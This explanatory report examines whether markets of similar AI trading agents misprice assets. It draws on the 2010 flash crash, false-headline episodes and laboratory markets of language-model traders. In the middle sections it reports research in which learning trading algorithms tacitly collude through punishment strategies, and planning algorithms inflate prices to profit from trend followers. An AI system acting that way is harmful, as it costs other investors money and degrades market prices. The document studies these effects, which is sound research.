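### May 6, 2010: selling that sped itself up

On May 6, 2010, the US stock market fell and recovered within about half an hour. The best evidence comes from a joint report by two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length and adds further analysis. Trading was already volatile that afternoon when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned.

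The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. It would try to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which 20,000 changed hands, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 did. This works well if high volume means that many buyers are around, but volume can also rise because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

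That happened on May 6. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs may hold a position for only seconds, were among the first to buy the contracts. Then they began to trade rapidly with one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Meanwhile, the value of outstanding orders to buy the futures had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the selling program responded to the rise in volume by sending more orders.

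By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Futures prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. But many individual shares were still falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

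Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts over four days. Among the accounts that regularly bought and sold without building up large positions, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. As a group, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, however, longer-term investors who were selling sold about 34,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. The usual intermediaries could absorb only a small part of the difference.

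The fast traders didn't behave very differently from usual either. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in how the traders' holdings related to prices while the market was falling. The traders bought at first, reached their usual limits and then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell steeply. They were all unwilling to hold many contracts for long, but they can't all have expected the price to fall, because some were buying what others sold.

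### What caused the flash crash?

The regulators' account begins with the large sale, but CME, which owns the exchange, objected. In a reply quoted by the finance blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running, and argued that the market was in trouble before the sale began. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) also found "no one culprit", although he thought the large sale sent an already nervous market into shock.

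Researchers have proposed other explanations. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, found unusual signs that market makers were trading against better-informed customers in the hours before the crash. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents suggestive evidence that the traders who normally keep prices in line across markets stopped doing so. If so, the seller could reach only the buyers in one market, though many more elsewhere might have bought at those prices.

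Kyle and Obizhaeva's comparison of five episodes suggests that speed mattered. The table shows how far their theory predicts prices would fall, given the amount sold and recent market conditions.

| Episode | Amount sold, as a share of average daily volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 crash | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| October 1987 crash | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Large futures sale three days later | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
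| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 28% | 11% | 9% |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

In 1929, brokers and banks spread forced sales over several weeks, and prices fell less than predicted. The two smallest of the five sales happened very fast and moved prices much more than predicted, but prices recovered within minutes. Kyle and Obizhaeva conjecture that speed explains the difference, though five episodes are too few to prove it. If they are right, a thousand AI agents that send their orders in the same minute could move the price far more than if they spread those orders over a week.

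The flash crash was a failure of liquidity made worse by feedback, and it is only weak evidence of shared overconfidence. The mutual fund company was reducing its risk, and there is no sign that it thought it had found something other traders had missed. The fast traders were trying not to hold contracts at all. The episode still shows that programs following sensible rules can together produce prices that almost nobody considers right.

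### One false headline, many readers

Market reactions to three false news reports more closely resemble the case of a thousand agents reading the same document. In each, traders reacted to a specific claim they could have checked. The price figures for these events come mainly from press reports at the time.

In September 2008, an old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy appeared without its original date in a list of popular stories on a Florida newspaper's website. Google's automated news service picked it up and treated it as new, and an employee of an investment research firm passed it on to users of Bloomberg's financial terminals. The airline was not filing for bankruptcy, but its parent company's shares fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes, and Nasdaq halted trading. It is unclear how much of the selling was automated.

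The sellers treated six-year-old public information as if the price did not yet reflect it. If bankruptcy would have made the shares worthless, a price of $3 implies about a 75% chance that the story was true, although a shortage of buyers may also have lowered the price. The shares partly recovered after the company denied the story, but ended the day down 11.2%. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, found that the share price remained unusually low for several days.

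In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 145 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes and recovered a few minutes later. Many observers blamed programs that traded on keywords in news and tweets. The speed of the fall makes this plausible, but programs that cancelled their buy orders when prices began to fall could have had much the same effect without processing any news or tweets.

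In April 2025, accounts on the social network X spread a false headline that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs for every country except China, and CNBC and Reuters repeated it. The headline seems to have come from a misreading of a television interview with one of his advisers. The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, and after the headline it was up as much as 3.4%. The White House called the report fake, and most of the gain disappeared within about half an hour. People did much of the spreading, and there appears to be no public breakdown of how much of the buying was automated.

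| False report | Price move | How long it lasted | Known part played by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines bankruptcy, 2008 | Shares down about 76% at the lowest point | Most of it for hours, some for days | Automated news service treated an old story as new; share of automated selling unknown |
| White House explosions, 2013 | Dow down about 1% | A few minutes | Fast automated trading very likely; news-reading programs suspected |
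| Tariff pause, 2025 | S&P 500 swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up | About half an hour | Unclear; people and news outlets spread the report |

Two days after the false tariff headline, Trump announced an actual 90-day pause for most countries, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5% in a day. The traders who reacted to the false report had therefore not obviously overestimated what a pause would be worth. Their main mistake was believing the report, and a price limit would not have protected them from that.

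Trading on a report before checking it can make sense for one agent but be a mistake when many identical agents do it at once. Suppose a share trades at $100 and will be worth $90 if a report is true. An agent that sells at $99 saves $9 if the report is true and loses $1 if it is false and the agent has to buy the share back at $100. Selling pays if the report is more than 10% likely to be true. If a thousand copies of the agent sell in the same second and it gets only $94, it saves $4 or loses $6, so the report would have to be more than 60% likely to be true. An agent that doesn't account for its copies will therefore sell on reports that are between 10% and 60% likely to be true, and lose money on average.

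This fits the three episodes, but it doesn't prove the traders made this mistake. Some may have known that thousands of others had seen the same headline, and rushed to trade ahead of them.

### Algorithms that traded alike without raising volatility

The best-known crashes are a biased sample, because people rarely write about the times when similar programs traded and nothing happened. Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied automated trading in euros, dollars and yen on a major currency market from September 2003 to December 2007. Their data recorded whether a person or a computer had acted on each side of a trade.

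The share of trades with a computer on both sides can be used to estimate how alike the programs were. Suppose computers place half the buy orders and half the sell orders. If orders are matched at random, a quarter of trades should have a computer on both sides. But if every computer buys in one minute and sells in the next, computers will never trade with one another. So if they trade with one another less often than they would by chance, that suggests the programs tend to be on the same side of the market.

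Chaboud and colleagues found evidence that the algorithms' strategies were highly correlated, and in an earlier version of the study they concluded that these strategies were less diverse than those of human traders. But they found no matching rise in volatility. In the published study, they concluded that the correlation did not appear to make the market work worse, "at least not on average".

One reason is that the programs were often right when they agreed. Suppose that a euro costs $1.20 and a dollar costs 100 yen. A euro should then cost 120 yen. If it costs 120.60, a trader can buy a euro for $1.20, sell it for 120.60 yen and exchange the yen for $1.206. Every program that detects the gap will make the same three trades, and together they will close it, which removes the profit and the reason to keep trading. This is an anchored strategy in Stein's sense, and a 2012 version of the study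 found some evidence that automated trading made such opportunities rarer. It also reports that people's trades accounted for more of the variation in exchange rates than computers' trades did, so the programs did not dominate these markets even though their trades were highly correlated.

An average can hide a rare disaster. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy earned an average of 0.15% a day in 2006 and 0.13% a day in the first eight months of 2007, even though the second period included a three-day loss about 7.6 times as large as normal variation would suggest. Similar currency programs could likewise make prices more accurate on ordinary days and still cause trouble on the rare day when they all had to sell.

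The currency data are therefore consistent with what happened in August 2007. Similar programs are mostly harmless when they correct a clear mispricing, can stop when it disappears and make up a modest part of the market. They are more dangerous when they follow a price trend or when losses force them to sell, especially if they trade with a lot of borrowed money.

### Which links the episodes support

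The table compares the episodes with the four links in the argument about AI agents.

| Episode | Did traders reach similar conclusions? | Did they think these were private? | Did they trade too heavily for the evidence? | Did the price move too far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | They used similar rules | No | They sold whatever the shares were worth | Probably, though other causes contributed |
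| August 2007 | Very likely | Partly: few knew how crowded the strategy was | Probably, through borrowing | Yes, when they closed their positions |
| May 2010 | No clear sign | No sign | No sign, though the seller traded too fast | Yes |
| False reports, 2008–2025 | Many did | Possible, but unproven | They trusted the reports too much | Yes |
| Currency trading, 2003–2007 | Often | Unknown | No sign | Not on average |

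August 2007 is the strongest evidence for the first three links together, but it differs from the AI worry at the last one. In the thousand-agent example, prices overshoot because everyone buys, whereas the damage in 2007 came when funds closed positions they had built up over years. The false reports match the last link better, since prices moved too far as traders acted on the news itself.

The second link has the least evidence behind it, because researchers could only infer what traders believed about one another from what they did.

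## Do markets made up of similar AI agents price assets well?

In a laboratory market, researchers set the value of a share themselves, and when the traders are language models, they can also read the reasons each agent gives for its orders. Researchers rarely know what a share was worth or what its traders were thinking in a real market.

The standard design goes back to an experiment that Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published in 1988. In one common version, each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per period. A share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, so 0.7 on average, and after the last period the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The share's fundamental value is the price at which it earns as much as cash:

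value = average dividend / interest rate = 0.7 / 0.05 = 14

Because the buyback price is also 14, the share's value stays constant. A trader who pays 20 and keeps the share gives up 1.0 in interest each period to collect 0.7 in dividends, and gets only 14 back at the end. Paying 20 makes sense only for someone who expects to resell the share, and the price must rise by more than 0.3 in the next period for that to be worthwhile.

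People often pay far more than 14 anyway. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 19 such markets with 342 participants. The average price was 31, and the highest was 102.

### The same asset in two experiments

Henning and colleagues then gave the same task to language models. In each period, agents submitted limit orders, and the market used the price at which the most shares could change hands. The agents saw past prices and their own trades, and could write notes for later periods. In each market, twenty copies of one model traded for 30 periods, and the researchers ran three markets for each of six models. The prompt gave the dividends, the interest rate and the buyback price, but the agent had to work out the value. The prompt also included a warning that the other traders might be "susceptible to the same influences as you".

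Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o typically kept the share's price within one unit of its value of 14. Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 overpriced it by several units, and Gemini 1.5 Pro underpriced it at first. All six models priced it much more accurately than people did.

Henning and colleagues also conclude that the agents' strategies varied less than people's, because the agents' final wealth varied less. Final wealth is an indirect measure of strategy. At a price of 14, buying or selling a share doesn't change a trader's expected wealth, so agents with quite different habits can finish with about the same amount. In markets with four copies of each model, average final wealth ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large. An agent that never traded would have expected to finish with about 674. Prices stayed near 14 in two of these three mixed markets, and the third produced a bubble with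 a lower peak than is usual among people.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, got much less reassuring results with the same asset, although their prompt stated that the share was always worth exactly 14. They tested 14 models, with 20 copies in each market and 20 trading periods. Six models kept the price within one unit of the stated value, but another six typically missed it by more than four. The table compares some results from the two experiments, using the square root of the average squared gap between price and value.

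| Traders | Typical gap from 14, Henning and colleagues | Typical gap from 14, Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | not tested | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | not tested | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | not tested | under 0.1 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in both experiments, and their prices were about six times further from the asset's value in the experiment whose prompt stated that value. Neither the models' ability nor a lack of information about the value can explain the difference, but other differences between the experiments might. For example, Ouyang and Sui's prompt showed prices from only the last three periods, while Henning and colleagues provided a longer history and set upper and lower limits on each order's price.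 Three markets per model is also a small sample. Until someone varies these details one at a time, a model's good record in one laboratory market is weak evidence of how it would do in another.

Newer models did better in some families, as the two Llama models show, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5.

### Paying more than the known value

Ouyang and Sui looked for the cause in the agents' forecasts, orders and written reasons. The agents expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% rise, they raised their forecast return for the next ten periods by four to six percentage points, although nothing else about the share had changed. They also acted on these forecasts without the inertia common among human investors, who often leave their portfolios alone even when their expectations change. That inertia limits the damage from a bad forecast.

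The researchers then had a language model score the agents' reasoning from 0 to 1 for each of 20 possible causes of bubbles. When the price was above 14, agents scored 0.2 higher than at other times for reasoning that the share was overpriced but that they could sell it to someone else later, and 0.18 higher for following trends. Their score for overconfidence was almost unchanged.

Changing the prompts gave a similar result. Encouraging all the agents to follow trends raised the average price from 17.0 to 22.3, and discouraging them lowered it to 15.4. The average was 17.9 when the prompts encouraged overconfidence and 16.1 when they discouraged it, but chance could easily account for either change.

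These bubbles therefore had a different cause from the one in the thousand-agent example. The agents knew what the share was worth and expected to profit from other buyers' mistakes. They may still have misjudged one another, because 20 copies that all plan to sell just before the price falls won't find enough buyers. A scoring system that looks for overconfident statements could miss this error, since an agent that never considers whether others share its plan has no reason to mention it.

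The agents' limit orders did not prevent the bubbles either, because the agents based their limits on what they thought the next buyer would pay. They had what Stein calls an anchor, but chose a strategy that did not use it.

### A market made of forecasts

*Machine Spirits* repeats a 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and colleagues in which participants forecast prices but never place an order. Six agents take part for 50 periods, and their forecasts determine the price:

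price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest rate, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. The prompt gives agents the dividend and the interest rate but not the fundamental value or the formula. Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by more than seven.

This rewards agents for agreeing, even when they are all wrong about the value. If all six keep forecasting 100 when the correct value is 60, the price is about 98 and each earns 93% of the maximum. If one switches to 60, the price falls only to about 92, and that agent earns nothing.

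The study tested 15 models and counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods in a row.

| Six traders of one kind | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 3.4 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 3.1 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 2.4 |
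| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 1.0 |

The researchers suggest that bubbles come mainly from models of middling ability. Weaker models extrapolate too crudely to start one, while the strongest calculate the asset's value and use that as their forecast. Models in between can detect that a price is accelerating and project it forward. Consistent with this, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning. The explanation fits o3 less well, which was among the more capable models in the study but produced a bubble every time.

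Some of the accurate pricing may also come from familiarity with the experiment. Given only the instructions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the original study and its main result, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes mentioned the price formula without being given it. But o3 could also identify the study and still did not price well. Company shares have no published solution, so forecasting 60 in this experiment is limited evidence that a model would value a real company well.

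### What happens when the models are mixed

Adding accurate models to a market doesn't always make its prices accurate. *Machine Spirits* ran 50 markets that each combined six different models. Only two of the models produced bubbles on their own, but bubbles formed in 52% of the mixed markets. Only the random seed differed between runs, yet prices stayed close to 60 throughout some runs and crashed repeatedly in others. In 12% of the runs, the market was fairly calm for the first 25 periods, then became much more volatile. The agents still shared much of their error. The gap between their average forecast and the price accounted for 41% of their squared forecast errors, and differences between the agents accounted for the rest.

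Ouyang and Sui also found that mixing two models in a market could narrow or widen a model's typical gap from the true value. In markets with 12 copies of each model, GPT-4o Mini's gap was 7.3, down from 10.3 in markets of only its own copies, while DeepSeek V3's rose from almost nothing to 1.4.

To see how a capable model adapts, *Machine Spirits* put GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash in separate markets, each with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models started by forecasting 60, lost money as a result, and began to follow the trend. GPT-5 Mini moved cautiously and earned an average of 320 per period, compared with 406 for the Qwen agents in its market. Gemini-3-Flash predicted what the other agents would forecast and adjusted its own forecast to match. It earned 536, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents.

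Gemini's better understanding didn't improve the market's pricing. With six Qwen agents, the price took 8.6 periods on average to fall to half its peak after a bubble. Replacing one of them with Gemini shortened this to 5.9 periods, but bubbles also built up slightly faster. GPT-5 Mini's presence slowed both the rise and the fall.

In a real market, a trader who knows that an asset priced at 98 is worth 60 can push the price down by selling it or selling it short. The agents in this experiment could only forecast, and they lost their earnings if they forecast the true value. The design therefore leaves out one of the main forces that correct prices, so its bubbles are probably larger and more frequent than if agents could trade against them. Ouyang and Sui's agents could sell shares they owned but not sell short, which weakens the same force.

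### How much depends on the instructions

The same model can trade very differently with a different prompt. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with a continuing order book, dividends and agents that had different strategies, information and starting wealth. The agents consistently followed the strategies in their prompts. In slides about the work, Lopez-Lira describes their trading as very sensitive to instructions. In another simulated market, Vidler found that building even a slight aversion to trading into the language model stopped all trading.

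How a model trades depends partly on its instructions, so Ouyang and Sui's results for GPT-4o may not hold for live agents, whose instructions come from their builders. If a thousand builders each write their own prompts, copies of one model could behave quite differently. If they all start from the same template, the agents share that too, and an instruction such as "follow strong trends" would affect every agent at once, as it did in Ouyang and Sui's markets.

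Memory seems to matter less, though only one experiment varied it. *Machine Spirits* changed how many of their own past answers agents could see, and its results held up. But its agents did not keep notes. In the two experiments with the buyback, an agent could write itself a rule after a few good trades and follow it for the rest of the market. Neither experiment tested how much this affected prices.

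### When a shared bias makes agents too cautious

Some trading programs learn by trial and error instead of reading text. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied such programs in an extended version of Kyle's market. A small number of speculators all know exactly what an asset is worth, and each uses its own learning algorithm to decide how much to trade. The algorithm keeps a table of how profitable it expects each order size to be in each situation. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random, and does so less and less often. After each trade it updates one entry:

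new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + discounted value of the next situation)

A larger α gives the latest result more weight.

Speculators can earn much more if they all trade less. In the earlier example of Kyle's market, ten competing traders earned a total of $14,374 from news that would have earned a lone trader $25,000. The ten could earn $25,000 between them if their combined purchases matched what the lone trader would buy. Any one of them could earn more by buying more, so people would normally need an agreement to limit their buying. The algorithms could not communicate, but they still learned to trade less than competitors would and earned more as a result.

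When there was little noise trading and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, the algorithms discouraged each other from trading heavily through a kind of punishment. The last price was a good indication of whether anyone had traded heavily. The algorithms learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large orders after a big one, so an algorithm that traded heavily faced tougher competition in the next round. This made holding back the better choice.

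With a lot of noise trading, prices reveal little about what rivals have done, and the algorithms became cautious for a different reason. Suppose a large order either makes $12 or loses $8, with equal probability, while a small order always makes $1. The large order is better because it makes $2 on average. An algorithm that loses $8 early on lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so it gets no further results to correct that estimate. One that makes $12 keeps placing large orders, and later results correct its estimate. Experience therefore corrects estimates that are too high but can leave ones that are too low. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) calls it "artificial stupidity" and calls the punishment strategy "artificial intelligence".

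Every algorithm that learns this way tends to develop the same bias. The speculators benefit as a group, because each one's caution leaves more profit for the others. Other people in the market are worse off, because the market becomes less liquid and the price reflects less of what the speculators know.

Here a shared error leads each agent to trade too little, rather than too heavily as in the argument about AI agents, and the price moves less than the evidence warrants. So knowing that agents share a bias isn't enough to predict which way the price will be wrong. The result is also a limited guide to the thousand-agent case, because the effect weakens as the number of speculators grows and because language models that read a report and place an order don't learn their habits through this process.

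### Algorithms that plan ahead

Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since studied algorithms that anticipate how today's trades will affect later opportunities. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes their model, which includes investors who buy when prices rise and arbitrageurs with limited ability to trade against them. When good news arrives, the algorithms all buy and push the price above the asset's value. The rise attracts trend followers, and the algorithms then sell at those traders' expense. Goldstein reports that the algorithms learn to do this without communicating, and that prices become more volatile.

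On a chart, this could look just like correlated overconfidence, because in both cases the price rises too far after good news and then falls back. But overconfident agents buy near the top and lose money, whereas these algorithms profit from the traders who follow them. An investigator would need records of each account's trades to tell the two apart.

Language models could also lose money to a planning algorithm. Ouyang and Sui's agents expected price rises to continue and traded readily on that expectation, and a planning algorithm needs traders like that to exploit. Nobody appears to have put the two kinds of agent in the same market.

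### When nobody is told the value

All of these experiments gave the agents the asset's value or enough information to calculate it. That makes mispricing easy to measure, but it gives the agents little chance to make the error that matters most in the thousand-agent case, where all the copies misread the same evidence. The 20 copies of DeepSeek V3 that held a price at 14 showed that they can use a figure from their prompt and resist a trend, but this doesn't show that they could agree on a sound estimate of a company's value.

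Suppose Ouyang and Sui's prompt had left out the value and the buyback price, and the agents had to estimate the average dividend from a company report. If every copy estimated 0.8 instead of 0.7, each would value the share at 16. The price could settle there with little disagreement or volatility and still be 14% too high. In *Machine Spirits*, all six copies of Gemini-3-Flash made the same correct forecast, which kept the price at 60. Had they all calculated 70 by mistake and kept forecasting it, the price would have stayed at about 69.5. Their forecasts would have nearly matched the price, giving them little reason to look for the error.

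The bubbles formed even though the agents had enough information to calculate the asset's value. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the prompt even stated the value, so those bubbles are good evidence that groups of similar agents can push a price too far from an asset's value without misjudging that value. The markets where prices stayed near the value are much weaker evidence that similar agents are safe, because the asset was unusually easy to value.

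A closer test would give copies of one model the same ambiguous report about an unnamed company and compare their prices with the company's later earnings. Repeating the test with a mixture of models would show how much of the error came from using copies. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a related study with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will use a simulated market to compare language-model portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. The announcement gave no findings.

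## When does similarity turn a shock into a crash?

In most of these laboratory markets, no shock hit the asset while the agents traded it. Real crashes usually start with a shock, such as unexpected news or a large sale, and similar traders can either absorb it or make it worse. Two 2026 simulations driven by language models' decisions produced both outcomes.

### A jump in value

Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which a single asset trades for 100 rounds. The asset's value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. Each AI agent sees recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate reading of the value, then decides how many shares to buy or sell. The other participants are noise traders and a market maker with a fixed spread of 0.5%. The price moves by the rule given earlier, which multiplies the average net order per trader by a factor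 δ.

Because the rule uses an average, the total number of traders makes no difference. Ten agents that each buy 30 shares move the price as far as a thousand agents that do the same. What matters is the proportion of traders that are AI agents, s, and the number of shares each agent trades per dollar of mispricing, λ. If we leave out the noise traders' orders and the limits on cash, the gap between value and price changes like this:

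gap next round = (1 − δ × s × λ) × gap this round

Suppose all the traders are AI agents, λ is 1.5, and the value has just jumped by $20. If δ is 0.5, the gap between price and value shrinks to $5 after one round and $1.25 after two. If δ is 1, the price overshoots by $10, then falls short by $5, and settles after a few more swings. If δ is above 1.33, each swing is larger than the last. The same agents can therefore steady a deep market and destabilise a thin one, even though they all know roughly what the asset is worth.

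The simulated market was deep enough for the AI agents to make prices more accurate. As they replaced noise traders, the average gap between price and value fell steadily for all three models tested. With only AI agents trading, the gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini traded the most shares per dollar of mispricing and Sonnet the fewest, so heavier trading went with more accurate prices, although three models are too few to establish a pattern. Ross and colleagues also mention that AI agents made the market less stable at its worst moments. Overshooting after a jump could cause this.

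### The same market with misleading commentary

Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the other, all eight claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

With the mixed comments, every order pushed the price towards the asset's value. With the misleading comments, only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did so, 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet. The pricing error grew with the proportion of AI agents, and when all the traders were AI agents, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of only noise traders.

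Each condition had only three runs, which is enough to detect an effect this large but not to measure it precisely or rank the models.

The effect is harder to interpret. The commentary told agents what to do, so an agent that obeyed it would trade towards a price of 77 to 80 when the asset was worth 100. Once the price got there, about half of the agent's orders would be purchases, which count as correct, and half would be sales, which don't. The accuracy figures for Haiku and Sonnet are therefore close to what obedience alone would produce.

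The size of the error suggests that the agents did more than follow the commentary. If they had followed it exactly, the price would have been about 22 below the value on average. Noise traders know nothing about the value, so the price in their market must be off by at least 10 on average, because no fixed price can be close to all three values of 100, 120 and 90. The agents' error was five times as large, which makes it at least 50. They may have kept selling after the price fell to the lower figure, which would be an overreaction even if the commentary were right. But the experiment didn't test whether they thought other traders had missed the commentary, so it is weak evidence of overconfidence as defined here. The result fits better with the finding that models put too much trust in opinions stated in words.

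The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because it never gave different agents comments that were wrong in different directions. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* comes closer to doing so. Its agents see the same market data, follow the same cautious risk rules and cannot communicate. Only the fraction of retrieved documents they have in common varies, and greater overlap led to herding.

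### How three models respond to bad news

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, gave models news without telling them how to trade on it. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 108 snapshots of a market, three times each. In every snapshot, the model held 300 shares, either just bought or at a 3% loss. The price had moved by between −6% and +6% in the last five minutes. Half the snapshots also contained an unsourced negative report about the company. The model had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold, and give a number of shares.

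When the report was present, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. DeepSeek and Luna also usually sold after two other kinds of bad news, both with the original prompt and with one that imitated a system with several analysts and a risk manager.

Without a report, the models behaved quite differently:

- Luna never traded.
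- DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. When the price had dropped 6%, it did so in 89% of cases.
- Gemini bought after falls in up to 67% of cases if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if they were losing money.

The models were sometimes sceptical. Wang and Saxena also showed them four false reports that had moved real markets. All three models always sold on one report, but on two others Luna nearly always held its shares and usually wrote that the report needed confirmation. Gemini was cautious about one famous case, but it sold in 96% of decisions when the wording made the event harder to recognise, so its caution seems to have come from remembering the incident rather than doubting the claim.

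### From one headline to a crash

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share that was always worth $100. Up to 800 agents held 300 shares each and bought or sold with the probabilities measured in the snapshots. An agent that sold placed one order for all its shares. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, about as long as TradingAgents, a widely used open-source trading system, takes to make one. The agents' decision times were staggered so that they didn't all act in the same second.

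The market also contained value traders, who bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. Ten minutes into the hour, a false headline reached about 93% of the agents. Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. Flash crashes occurred in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave nearly the same results.

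With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of 9.6% at its lowest point, then recovered because the value traders bought shares. The agents' clients lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings.

The market's rules explain why so few agents were enough. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If others sell at a steady rate, the price falls until the value traders' purchases match those sales:

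fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

In another test, an outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50 at that rate, and the price in the simulation fell by 2.6%. Four hundred agents together also own 120,000 shares, and those that see the headline own about 112,000 of them. Their orders all arrive within about four minutes of the first, at a rate of 467 shares a second, for which the formula gives a fall of $5.83. This fall is more than twice as large, even though the agents sell slightly fewer shares than the outside seller, because they sell them in less than half the time.

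The rest of the fall comes from selling whole positions at once. An order for 300 shares immediately lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market, and by up to 60 cents after sharp price moves have thinned the market. Because the orders arrive at random times, several sometimes land within a few seconds, before the value traders can respond.

This bunching matters most with 200 agents. Their average selling rate would lower the price by only about $2.90, yet most runs crashed. When each agent instead split its sale into four orders spread over its four-minute cycle, none of the runs with 200 agents crashed. Every run with 400 agents still crashed, because their average selling rate alone was enough to lower the price by more than $5.

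An agent that sold alone on the false headline would have lost almost nothing, because it would have received close to $100 for shares worth $100. The loss came from hundreds of other agents placing the same order within a few minutes.

True news had a similar effect. When the share's value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. The agents traded as if no others had reached the same conclusion, but the experiment gave them little chance to do otherwise. The prompt did not mention other agents, and the order format had no place for a minimum price, so an agent had no way to place an order that would sell at $99 but not at $90.

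### Selling because the price has fallen

DeepSeek agents also tend to sell after a fall when their positions are already losing money, which could turn a modest decline into a crash without any news. The first fall puts some agents' positions at a loss, so they sell, and their selling puts more positions at a loss. The outside sale of 120,000 shares lowered the price by 2.6% on its own. With 200 DeepSeek agents in the market, the sale led to a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents, in 94%.

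Wang and Saxena also simulated a larger outside sale that by itself lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 flash crash. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents to the market deepened the fall to 13.8%. With 400 of them it was 17.3%, and with 800 it reached 23.7%. Luna agents made no difference because they didn't respond to prices. Gemini agents had a smaller effect than DeepSeek agents.

The price fell more when agents made decisions more often. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%, because more of them sold before the value traders had absorbed the earlier sales.

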